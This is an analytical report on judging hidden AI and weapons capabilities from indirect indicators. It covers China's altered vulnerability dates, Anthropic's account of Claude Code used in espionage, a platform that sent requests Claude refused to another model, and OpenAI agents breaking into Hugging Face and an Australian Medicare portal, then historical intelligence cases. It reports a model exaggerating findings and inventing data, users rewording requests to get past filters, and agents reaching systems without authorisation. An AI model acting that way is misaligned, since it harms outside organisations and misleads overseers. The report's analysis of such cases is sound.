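Comparisons within a batch avoid the first problem. Microsoft disclosed a group of flaws on 11 April 2017. CNNVD published two low-severity ones after 36 days and four higher-severity ones after 57. In a batch from Cisco, the low-severity flaws took 42 days and the others took 148. Serious flaws might need more checking, but the two late entries that Recorded Future examined closely contained no extra analysis.

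Recorded Future also examined 32 flaws exploited by malware that it linked to Chinese state hackers. NVD published 31 of them before CNNVD, which was normally first 43% of the time. This is weak evidence that CNNVD delayed publishing those flaws, because NVD was also first for 11 of 13 flaws exploited by the Equation Group, a hacking group associated with the US National Security Agency. If the true rates were the same for both groups, a gap at least this large in the same direction would arise by chance about 20% of the time. NVD probably publishes notorious flaws quickly whoever exploits them. CNNVD was also quick to publish the flaws linked to Chinese hackers, with 30 of the 32 appearing within six days of disclosure.

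### The altered dates

When Recorded Future rechecked CNNVD in February 2018, the publication delays had almost disappeared from its records. Recorded Future's *China Altered Public Vulnerability Data to Conceal MSS Influence* reports that CNNVD had backdated 267 of the 268 entries it originally published late, by an average of 57 days. CNNVD had also backdated 72 of another 75 late entries that Recorded Future identified only in its second study. A sample of ordinary entries showed no changes.

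Recorded Future had explained its method in 2017 but had not published the full list of late flaws. CNNVD's staff must therefore have applied the method to their own data to find which dates to change. Recorded Future could prove the changes because it had saved the original dates, including screenshots from October 2017.

The altered dates are very strong evidence that someone wanted to hide the delays. They are somewhat weaker evidence that the delays had helped spies, because an agency embarrassed by a report on its slowness could have made the same changes. Recorded Future goes too far in regarding the changes as tacit confirmation that the ministry reviewed the flaws, and in seeing no other logical explanation for them.

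Publishing the indicator gave the people it exposed a reason to corrupt it and showed them how. Anyone who repeated the test on the altered data would have found four flaws published late instead of 343 and concluded that nothing was wrong. The false dates could also hurt bystanders. A company hacked through the Office flaw in May 2017 would now appear to have ignored an April warning that CNNVD did not actually publish until June.

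Recorded Future says it can still identify flaws the ministry may be exploiting, but it shares its techniques for doing so only with its customers. This keeps the techniques from CNNVD, but it also prevents independent researchers from checking them.

### China's 2021 reporting rule

Since September 2021, Chinese regulations have required makers of network products to report flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours. The rules also restrict publishing a flaw before a fix exists and forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

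The state can therefore learn of many flaws before the public does. If the industry ministry shares these reports with the security ministry, spies can assess a flaw without causing the delay in CNNVD publication that Recorded Future measured. Finding no delays today would therefore not show that spies had stopped reviewing flaws.

Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to Chinese state groups' growing use of previously unknown flaws. The timing fits, but the groups may also have become more skilled.

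Neither database shows whether a person or an AI model found a flaw. Publication delays can indicate a spy agency's interest in particular flaws, but not its AI capability.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

AI companies can observe some attacks directly because the attackers send requests to their models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an operation the company had detected in mid-September. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

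Anthropic's most widely repeated claim about the attack is that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. It inferred this from the pace and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, but published no data to let others check the figure. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its summary from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total at the peak, often several per second. Even the corrected speed is too fast for a person, but ordinary automated hacking software can reach it.

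The percentage measures the amount of activity, not its difficulty. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the results. But people in the group first had to build the software that directed Claude. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls this the hardest part of the system. He thinks the operation would have needed a team of about ten without Claude. That is the closest thing to a public estimate of uplift in this case, and it comes from Anthropic, whose model the attackers used.

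Outside experts objected mainly to the missing evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces that let defenders recognise the same attacker elsewhere. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) points out that other organisations therefore couldn't tell whether the group had attacked them too. Klein said Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for coming forward but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

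Others doubted the account itself. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes one researcher who called it a "marketing stunt". Anthropic benefits if people think its models are powerful, but it also admitted that its safeguards had failed for a time and that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented data. A pure advertisement would probably have left out these admissions. Murray suggests that Claude's errors may explain why so few of the intrusions succeeded. If "a handful" of successes means three to six, the success rate was 10–20%, but nobody knows how a human team would have done against the same targets.

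It is now hard to doubt that AI agents can do this kind of work, because Mythos Preview completed a full simulated network attack in 2026. But such tests can't show how much of the work Claude did in September 2025.

The evidence for Chinese involvement is also mostly private. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of known Chinese groups, and targets that would interest the Ministry of State Security. The hackers mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday, but working hours are easy to fake, so they are weak evidence on their own. Klein said there was other evidence he could not reveal. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

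Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use an American model whose developer was likely to catch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, to send a message to Washington. If the attack was partly a signal, analysts should be wary of treating it as typical. A simpler explanation is that the group wanted the best tool available and expected not to be caught. Anthropic's later cases favour this explanation, because they include many users in blocked countries who went to considerable trouble to use Claude without being identified.

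### What later cyber cases add

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Others involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands payment. In one of those attacks, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting access credentials for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

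Anthropic concludes that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind it. Analysts have long treated complex attacks on many targets as evidence of a large, well-funded team, often working for a state. If a lone criminal with an AI agent can now run such an attack, it becomes weaker evidence of a state's involvement (its likelihood ratio falls towards 1). Analysts then have to rely more on the choice of targets, or on evidence from outside the attack, such as the recruitment that exposed contractors in Hainan.

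None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, Fable and Mythos, so attackers did not need them to do serious damage. The absence of these models from the cases does not show that they are safe from misuse, because Anthropic restricts their cyber abilities and can report only the misuse it notices.

### A grant application on chikungunya virus

The September report also contains five cases from biology. Anthropic believes no company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for biological weapons. The cases involve research plans, grant applications and data analysis, not attacks, so they are much better evidence of what people were trying to do than of what they achieved.

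In May 2026, an automated filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe joint pain. The proposal was for gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, in this case the ability to spread and to evade immunity. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians but would do the work at a military research institute.

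That combination led Anthropic to investigate further, and it traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists at civilian or military institutions, access to AI models from countries Anthropic does not serve. The developer had set up the platform to send a question to a competitor's model if Claude refused it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. Claude later helped edit papers or reports from the same chikungunya research, so Anthropic inferred that the work had gone beyond a proposal.

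An analyst can learn from a grant application the organism, the aim, the methods and the place where the work will happen. The applicant writes it before doing most of the research, and a published paper would reveal similar information only a year or more later. The logs also showed a change in wording that outsiders would have missed. The application described the alterations to the virus as gains of function, but the later documents described them as losses. The researchers may have changed the wording to avoid the filter or disguise the work, or their results may have turned out to be losses.

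The logs do not establish that anyone wanted a weapon, and Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld names and countries partly because it was uncertain about the scientists' aims. The work could also help with vaccines, and armies have ordinary reasons to study chikungunya, because it can incapacitate soldiers in tropical countries. The US Army developed an experimental vaccine against it in the 1980s. Without the names, outsiders can't examine the institute's other work for clues about its aims.

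The other biology cases are at least as ambiguous:

| Subject | What Anthropic observed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | A researcher spent weeks planning work on how the virus adapts to mammals | The work could help to spot a natural pandemic strain early |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A customer had Claude draft a complete grant application in about an hour | The stated aim was to weaken the virus |
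| Venoms | A researcher built a tool for designing toxin-like molecules | The declared purpose was new medicines, including painkillers |
| Toxins | A researcher asked Claude to keep the substances vague in official progress reports | Secrecy may protect a discovery as well as a weapon |

Anthropic estimates that the bird flu researcher got mainly clerical help, because its filters left only its weakest models available for that work. The seriousness of a request does not show how much uplift the user received, since a researcher could ask a weak model about a very dangerous virus and learn almost nothing new.

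Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search gives a rough idea of the ratio of innocent to worrying projects, which few indicators in this field do. But the report does not give the number of efforts with dual-use potential, so readers cannot calculate a base rate.

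### Whom the logs miss

A provider's logs cover only people who use its models. If a laboratory runs an open-weight model on its own computers, no outside company sees its prompts. American providers also have no record of models developed inside an army or a ministry. Users who do appear in the logs may do their most sensitive work elsewhere. A Chinese defence researcher in Anthropic's report used Claude to build targeting software while running a separate model on an internal network.

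These gaps are unlikely to be random. Suppose that 30% of a country's civilian laboratories use Claude through resellers but only 5% of its covert weapons projects do. A laboratory's mere presence in the logs would then be evidence against a weapons project, with a likelihood ratio of one sixth. What the laboratory asks could easily outweigh that, but an analyst should not treat the most visible laboratories as the most dangerous ones. (These figures are invented.)

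Anthropic accuses DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers to train their own models. Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days, including surveillance data from someone Anthropic thought was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. DeepSeek's traffic exposed login details for a Russian defence agency's database. The forwarded requests gave Anthropic an unusual view of how people who had deliberately chosen a Chinese service used it. This access may not last now that Anthropic's report has made it public.

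The filters also affect what a provider finds. Anthropic discovered the chikungunya project because a filter blocked a request. The filters barely interfered with the work on venoms and toxins, because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from making known biological weapons, not experts from exploring new molecules. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider keeps no record of their requests. A rise in reported cases could therefore mean more misuse, better filters or longer record-keeping.

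### Hugging Face and the Medicare portal

In two incidents in 2026, OpenAI was testing or evaluating its own agents when they broke into outside systems. Nobody had ordered the attacks, and OpenAI did not want to advertise them. This makes them better evidence of capability than a demonstration that a developer has chosen and rehearsed.

In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI did not realise that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July, when it contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials that its investigation had found.

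The incident also exposed a model that outsiders might otherwise never have heard of. According to CyberScoop, the main attacker was an internal research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI had not intended for public use. The attack showed what AI models could do against a network with defenders, which AISI's simulated networks lacked. It did not show that a member of the public could have done the same, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity.

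In late August the research organisation METR found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, rather than the one or two estimated earlier, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). An analyst assessing the incident in July would therefore have attributed the work of hundreds of agents to one or two. The later account is also limited, because OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which worked on the review together, to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

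The other incident happened earlier but took much longer to emerge. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public information. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September it emailed a public address for reporting security problems, and Australian staff first saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)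 reported the public announcement on 24 September.

The disclosure lag depends on which event an analyst counts. The table uses the attack dates of 11 July, given by Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, and 19 June:

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Victim knew of the intrusion | within 5 days | 84 days |
| OpenAI knew its agents were responsible | 9 days | within 54 days |
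| Public knew of the intrusion | 5 days | 97 days |
| Public knew who was responsible | 10 days | 97 days |
| Detailed account or documents appeared | 46 days | 157 days |

The Hugging Face figures may be a few days too low, because METR found that the attack lasted six days and some activity may have begun before 11 July.

Most of the difference comes from detection. Hugging Face noticed hundreds of agents attacking its systems, while the Australian government failed to notice a single agent on a statistics website. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed the Medicare breach might never have come to light without the company's email. He also described the breach as "not super-sophisticated", so the delay in discovering it is not evidence of advanced stealth, since ordinary weaknesses in monitoring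 were enough to hide it.

Australia is considering a law that would make companies report such incidents. A 72-hour deadline, like the one in New York's RAISE Act, would have shortened only the delay after OpenAI found the breach. If the 72 hours had started on 12 August, Australia would have heard by 15 August, 57 days after the intrusion instead of 83. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after August to "validating and investigating the facts". Kwon later said the company should have warned those affected sooner, even with partial information.

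A government or a criminal group would have no such duty and no reason to send an email. The measured lags come from a company that eventually admitted responsibility, so lags for other attackers could be much longer. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, but those organisations need not make the warnings public.

Estimates of the typical lag based on known incidents are also too low, because the incidents with the longest lags have not yet surfaced. A list compiled in December 2026 can include an intrusion from June only if it came to light within about six months, and one from November only if it came to light within a few weeks. An analyst who averaged the lags on such a list might wrongly conclude that companies were disclosing incidents faster, because the slowest disclosures from recent months were still to come.

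## How well did such indicators work for past weapons programmes?

Nobody can yet check most inferences about secret AI capabilities, because the companies and governments that hold the records have not opened them. For some older weapons programmes, a military defeat, an inspection or a defector eventually revealed what existed, so historians can compare it with what outsiders believed.

Allied analysts estimated German tank production accurately, and UN inspectors correctly concluded that Iraq was hiding a biological weapons programme. Western governments badly underestimated the Soviet biological programme, and in 2002 American intelligence agencies described Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Four cases are too few to show how often such methods work. They are also famous partly because of how they turned out, as is Flerov's inference from the vanished fission papers. But the records are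 good enough to show why each inference succeeded or failed.

### German tanks

At first, the Allies estimated German arms production by extrapolating from pre-war figures or from the equipment that German units were supposed to have. Spies and prisoners gave so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for almost any figure. In early 1943 the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began studying the markings on captured equipment instead, as Ruggles and Brodie (1947) describe in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*.

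German factories put serial numbers on tanks so that the army could order the right spare parts and trace faults. Suppose that a factory numbers its tanks from 1 upwards without gaps, and that the enemy captures a random few. If *k* is the number of captured tanks and *m* is the highest serial number among them, the estimated total *N* is:

N = m + m/k − 1

For example, five captured tanks have the serial numbers 14, 51, 77, 102 and 120. The factory must have made at least 120 tanks. Below 120 there are 115 unseen numbers, an average of 23 per captured tank. The formula assumes a gap of the same size above the highest number, so the estimate is 120 + 23 = 143. If the true total is 143, an estimate from five tanks will typically be wrong by about 24, and one from 20 tanks by about 6. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) calls the formula the best linear unbiased estimator,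 meaning it is right on average and varies less than any other unbiased estimate that is a weighted sum of the serial numbers.

In practice, each type of tank had its own series of numbers, and the series had gaps. Manufacturers did not always use up the bands of numbers they received, and they skipped to the next block of 100 when a design changed. Among the Mark II tanks in the sample, 42% had numbers in the first quarter of a block and only 10% in the last quarter. The analysts used this pattern to estimate how many numbers had gone unused.

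After the war, German government records provided the true monthly output:

| Month | Estimate from serial numbers | Allied intelligence estimate of August 1942 | German records |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 1,000 | 122 |
| June 1941 | 244 | 1,550 | 271 |
| August 1942 | 327 | 1,550 | 342 |

The serial-number estimates were 39% too high for 1940, 10% too low for 1941 and 4% too low for 1942. The conventional estimates were between four and a half and eight times the actual figures. Ruggles and Brodie attribute these overestimates to a myth of German invincibility that grew out of the quick victories in Poland and France.

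The comparison slightly overstates the new method's advantage, because the embassy's analysts did not start studying tanks until 1943, when they could also use captured log books and repair records. The analysts later became much faster, and by January 1945 they knew how many Panther tanks Germany had built in November 1944.

Their most impressive estimate came from only two Panther tanks. Each tank had 48 rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre carried the number of its mould. The analysts used these numbers to work out how many moulds existed, and asked British manufacturers how many tyres one mould could produce. They estimated that Germany built 270 Panthers in February 1944, and the true figure was 276. The close match was probably partly luck, because the method assumed that the tyre factories were working at full capacity.

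Some estimates were poor. The analysts underestimated the production of assault guns by 71% for 1942 and 62% for 1943, because the people who recorded markings in the field neglected these vehicles. One collector had a reputation for favouring Panther tanks. Markings on the guns themselves indicated the right total, but the analysts did not adopt it.

They made the opposite mistake with the V-1 flying bomb. They estimated that Germany had made 18,000 in June and July 1944, when the real number was probably no more than 6,000. They had counted components correctly, but a shortage of sheet metal was holding up final assembly.

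After 1940 the Germans tried to hide who made their tanks by replacing manufacturers' names with three-letter codes. The analysts could break the codes because Krupp's factory in Magdeburg filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code in its place, and army inspectors kept using the same personal stamps. The factories could easily have removed the serial numbers too, but they stayed because the army needed them to repair tanks.

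### Iraq's growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons and long-range missiles. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to check that Iraq complied. For four years Iraq claimed that its biological work had been basic military research by ten people.

UNSCOM's inspectors tested this claim partly with a material balance, which compares the amount of a substance that came in with the amount that people have used or still hold:

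unexplained remainder = imports − legitimate use − remaining stock

Growth medium is the nutrient mixture in which laboratories and factories grow microbes. Hospitals need small amounts to diagnose infections. According to FAS, inspectors tried to account for growth medium and equipment in the autumn of 1994, and the review strengthened their suspicion that a factory called Al Hakam had made biological weapons.

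The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995) reports that an Iraqi government import agency bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium in 1988, supposedly for hospitals. Iraq's hospitals used less than 0.2 tonnes a year, so this was almost 200 years' supply of a product with a guaranteed life of four or five years. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes still in storage, and about 17 tonnes were missing.

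Iraq said the large purchase had been a one-off mistake and that rioters had destroyed the missing medium, along with the paperwork, in hospitals after the war. It said the medium had gone only to regions that later had riots. The inspectors found that Iraq had not tried to resupply those hospitals, although it had tonnes of the same medium in good condition. They also had information about further purchases in 1989 and 1990, which undermined the claim of a one-off mistake. Iraq produced documents to show that the medium had reached the health ministry, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

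The inspectors relied on other evidence as well as the medium. Iraq described Al Hakam as an animal-feed plant, but its design included costly safety features that such a plant would not need, and Iraq had given false information about where some of its equipment would go. The inspectors concluded there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the medium and equipment partly to make biological weapons.

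On 1 July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme, but denied putting any agents into weapons. In August, General Hussein Kamel, who had led Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Within days Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads, according to a second United Nations *Note by the Secretary-General* (October 1995).

It is hard to say how much the material balance contributed to Iraq's admissions. *The Nature and Amounts of Iraq's Stored BW Material Remain Unresolved*, part of a US Senate report, quotes UNSCOM's view that Iraq made the July admission when confronted with the evidence about growth medium. But Iraq also wanted the Security Council to lift the oil embargo, and in May Iraq's deputy prime minister had offered to discuss the biological programme if that looked likely. The larger admission in August followed Kamel's departure rather than a new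 calculation. The missing medium probably made Iraq's earlier denial untenable, and the embargo gave Iraq a reason to admit to the programme.

The inspectors also had powers that no outside analyst has. Iraq was legally required to declare its past programmes, and inspectors could visit sites without notice, install cameras and question staff. Foreign governments gave them information about suppliers. Without this access, they could not have learned how much medium hospitals used or how much remained in storage, so they could not have calculated how much of the imported medium was unaccounted for.

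Even with this access, the method showed only that something was wrong, not how many weapons Iraq had made. Once Iraq knew which figure the inspectors were checking, it could also try to make its accounts add up. The inspectors suspected that Iraq had written its next account of production and consumption, in July 1995, to explain away the missing medium. They later reported, in an annex to the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), that they could not present a material balance for the biological programme because neither side of it had a firm basis. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, concluded that a country could keep an advanced biological programme secret through four years of inspections.

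### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also worked on vaccines and medicines.

Western governments did have some indicators. American satellites photographed suspicious sites, and émigrés described secret research. In the spring of 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological facility. American officials suspected an accident at the facility. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and several respected American scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, thought this was plausible.

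President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992, more than a decade after the outbreak, that the military had caused it. In 1994 a team led by Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. The map of victims was a much better indicator than the outbreak itself, because contaminated meat would not have caused cases in a pattern that matched the wind. But the researchers could not collect the addresses until the Soviet Union had collapsed. Even a correct inference in 1979 would have exposed only one army site, not Biopreparat.

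Another American accusation probably made sceptics harder to persuade. In 1981 the United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins, known as "yellow rain", for attacks in South-East Asia. Scientists who examined the yellow spots found that they were mostly pollen, and most came to believe they were bee droppings.

The scale of Biopreparat became clear mainly through people who had worked there. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme much larger and more advanced than Western analysts had believed. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy director, moved to the United States in 1992 and later put its workforce at about 30,000. Outsiders can't confirm everything the two men said, but their accounts agreed on the essentials. British and American officials who visited four Biopreparat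 sites in January 1991 saw facilities consistent with those accounts.

Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, yet it escaped a proper assessment for about 15 years. A material balance would not have helped. The Soviet Union had a large industry that grew microbes for medicines and animal feed, and it could make much of its own equipment and supplies. Foreigners knew neither the total quantity nor how much went to legitimate uses, and the convention provided no inspectors to find out. Biopreparat's managers also expected foreign intelligence services to look for it, so it had a civilian cover.

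### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. They obtained samples from a shipment seized on its way to Iraq. The tubes could serve as rotors in gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons, or as the bodies of small artillery rockets.

The CIA thought the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employed the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed with the Department of Energy. In October 2002 a joint estimate by the American agencies nevertheless judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, and the majority called the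 tubes "compelling evidence".

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion of March 2003, found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its ability to make nuclear weapons after 1991. It concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes. In 2005 the WMD Commission, created by President George W. Bush, explained how the agencies had gone wrong. Its *Case Study* on Iraq points out that the tubes had exactly the same dimensions, and were made of the same material, as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

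The analysts asked whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge, and nearly everyone agreed that they could. They should also have asked how likely Iraq was to order such tubes if it only wanted rockets. That was quite likely, since Iraq already made rockets from tubes like these.

Iraq said the tubes were for rockets. It would have said so whether it was building rockets or hiding centrifuges, so the statement had a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should not have changed the analysts' view of what the tubes were for. The CIA instead suggested that the explanation was probably a "cover story". The commission thought the analysts had built a theory that was almost impossible to disprove, because they counted contrary facts as signs of concealment.

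Iraq had specified the tubes more precisely than ordinary rockets seemed to require, which appeared to support the CIA's view. The Iraq Survey Group found several explanations, including a wish for better accuracy and a decision to return to the rocket's original Italian design. Some engineers had also tightened the specifications to look effective to a demanding boss. A foreign analyst could hardly have guessed that last reason, which shows that an innocent explanation can exist even when no outsider can think of it.

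The agencies had other indicators, such as Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines and its efforts to keep its nuclear scientists together. The Department of Energy rejected the argument about the tubes, but these other indicators persuaded it to agree with the majority that the nuclear programme had restarted. Of the agencies that took part in the estimate, only the State Department's bureau disagreed.

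This mistake was partly a reaction to an earlier one. In November 1990 American analysts thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer. In 2002 they were afraid of missing a programme again. The commission accepts that their suspicion was a reasonable starting point, but says it hardened into a presumption, so that analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

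### The supposed mobile laboratories

The October 2002 estimate also said that Iraq had mobile facilities for making biological weapons. Nearly all the information about them came from one Iraqi source, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Department officials who collected his reports had not properly vetted him, and CIA analysts trusted the reports partly because they fitted what they already believed. The agencies also used a second source whom they had identified as a fabricator.

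Serious doubts about Curveball arose before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN in February 2003, but nobody passed them on to him. The commission also describes how frequent briefings on one subject could look like growing confirmation when they all came from the same person.

After the invasion of Iraq, Kurdish forces seized one suspicious trailer and American troops found another. Both were fitted with tanks and pipes. Analysts had expected to find mobile laboratories, and the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency judged both trailers to be biological weapons laboratories. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, lists that judgement as disputed. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to produce hydrogen, and it found no evidence of mobile biological weapons facilities.

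The old material balances also contributed to the error. Analysts assumed Iraq still had some weapons and supplies from before 1991 partly because it had failed to account for them. Iraq had secretly destroyed much of its stock in 1991, without inspectors present or records good enough to prove it later. The unexplained remainder, which in 1995 had been good evidence of what Iraq had done in the past, was poor evidence by 2002 of what it still possessed.

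### Conditions for success

Four conditions separate the successes from the failures fairly well:

| Case | Mechanical link to quantity | Known innocent demand | No awareness of being watched | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German tanks | Yes, one number per tank | Not needed, since only tanks carried the numbers | Partly, as Germany hid names but kept the numbers | Engines and gearboxes with their own numbers |
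| Iraq's growth medium | Partly, for the missing amount but not for weapons | Yes, under 0.2 tonnes a year | Partly, as Iraq was secretive in 1988 but did not expect inspectors | Site visits and information from suppliers |
| Biopreparat | No | No | No | None before the defectors |
| Tubes and mobile laboratories | No | Rockets were known, but most analysts dismissed them | No | Available for the tubes, but outvoted |

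For AI, physical indicators can be used to estimate hardware. An analyst can estimate power use from cooling towers, and then a rough number of chips from the power use, much as the embassy's analysts estimated the number of Panthers from tyre moulds. But the number of chips doesn't reliably indicate what a model can do. Inferring a dangerous model from a large chip order repeats the mistake made with the flying bombs, because the developer may lack the necessary data or algorithms, just as sheet metal was lacking for the bombs.

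A material balance also requires something that people use up or that can be in only one place at a time. Growth medium and chips qualify, but software does not. If a thief copies a model's weights, the owner still has them, so nothing appears to be missing from anyone's accounts. UNSCOM's inspectors dug up the remains of Iraqi missiles to confirm their destruction, but an inspector cannot confirm that a developer has deleted a model by looking for what is left of it.

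AI most clearly fails the condition that innocent demand be low. Iraq's purchase stood out because it was almost 200 times what its hospitals used in a year. A cluster that could train a biological model like Evo 2 in 90 days needs about 1 MW, less than 0.01% of the total power of the data centres in Epoch AI's database, and the same chips could be serving a chatbot or designing a drug. Purchases with few ordinary buyers are more promising indicators. Few companies need Cambodian linguists, and an analyst could similarly count the ordinary buyers of a specialised laboratory service or an unusual biological dataset.

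AI developers and governments also know that people are watching. China changed the dates in its vulnerability database after researchers published what the delays revealed. So the best traces are those that people left before anyone thought to look, like Iraq's orders from 1988, or those they can't remove without harming their own work, like the serial numbers on German tanks. Cooling equipment is in the second group because chips would overheat without it.

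Outsiders can independently test released models, especially those with open weights, but there is usually no independent check on a secret model. No international body can inspect AI developers without notice or demand their records as UNSCOM could in Iraq, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. An independent check also helps only if decision-makers heed it. In 2002 the US government's own nuclear experts were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but the other agencies overruled them.

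Counting the chips in large data centres is therefore most like counting tanks. A small covert project that uses AI to design pathogens would be more like Biopreparat, with legitimate work as cover, ordinary supplies and no inspectors. It would also need far fewer people than Biopreparat's 30,000 employees, which would leave fewer potential defectors.

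## How can several weak indicators be combined?

An analyst can combine several weak indicators by adding them into a score, multiplying their likelihood ratios, or comparing how well different explanations account for them. Adding assumes that strength in one area makes up for weakness in another. Multiplying assumes that the indicators are independent, and comparing explanations assumes that the true one is among those considered.

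### Composite scores

A composite score puts every indicator on a common scale, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight₁ × indicator₁) + (weight₂ × indicator₂) + …

Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can change the ranking. Schmid, in *An Open-Source Method for Assessing National Scientific and Technological Standing*, written for RAND, ranks nine countries on four measures of AI research in 2017 and 2018:

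- the number of papers among the most-cited 10% worldwide
- the number of collaborations between a country's research organisations, as a share of all possible ones
- the number of patents, adjusted for quality
- the number of organisations that published a paper or obtained a patent

The United States came first on everything except patents, where China led. The quality adjustment multiplies a country's patent count by the average number of countries in which owners filed each patent, divided by the world average. It reduces China's patent count from 5.4 times the US count to 2.9 times.

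Schmid doesn't combine the four measures, because earlier research found that different weights produce different rankings. In his figures, Japan and France tie on a simple average of the four ranks. Doubling the weight on patents puts Japan ahead, and doubling the weight on collaboration puts France ahead. The American lead is more robust, since China would overtake the United States on this average only if patents had more than half the total weight.

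Published indices disagree even more. *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a US Federal Reserve note, compares four of them. China ranks 2nd in Stanford's index, 11th in the World Intellectual Property Organization's, 23rd in Oxford Insights' and 30th in the International Monetary Fund's. India's rank ranges from 4th to 71st. Haag warns that the choice of indicators and weights can hide important differences and penalise countries with unusual strategies. The indices also measure different things, such as government readiness and general innovation, so they would disagree even if they all used sensible weights.

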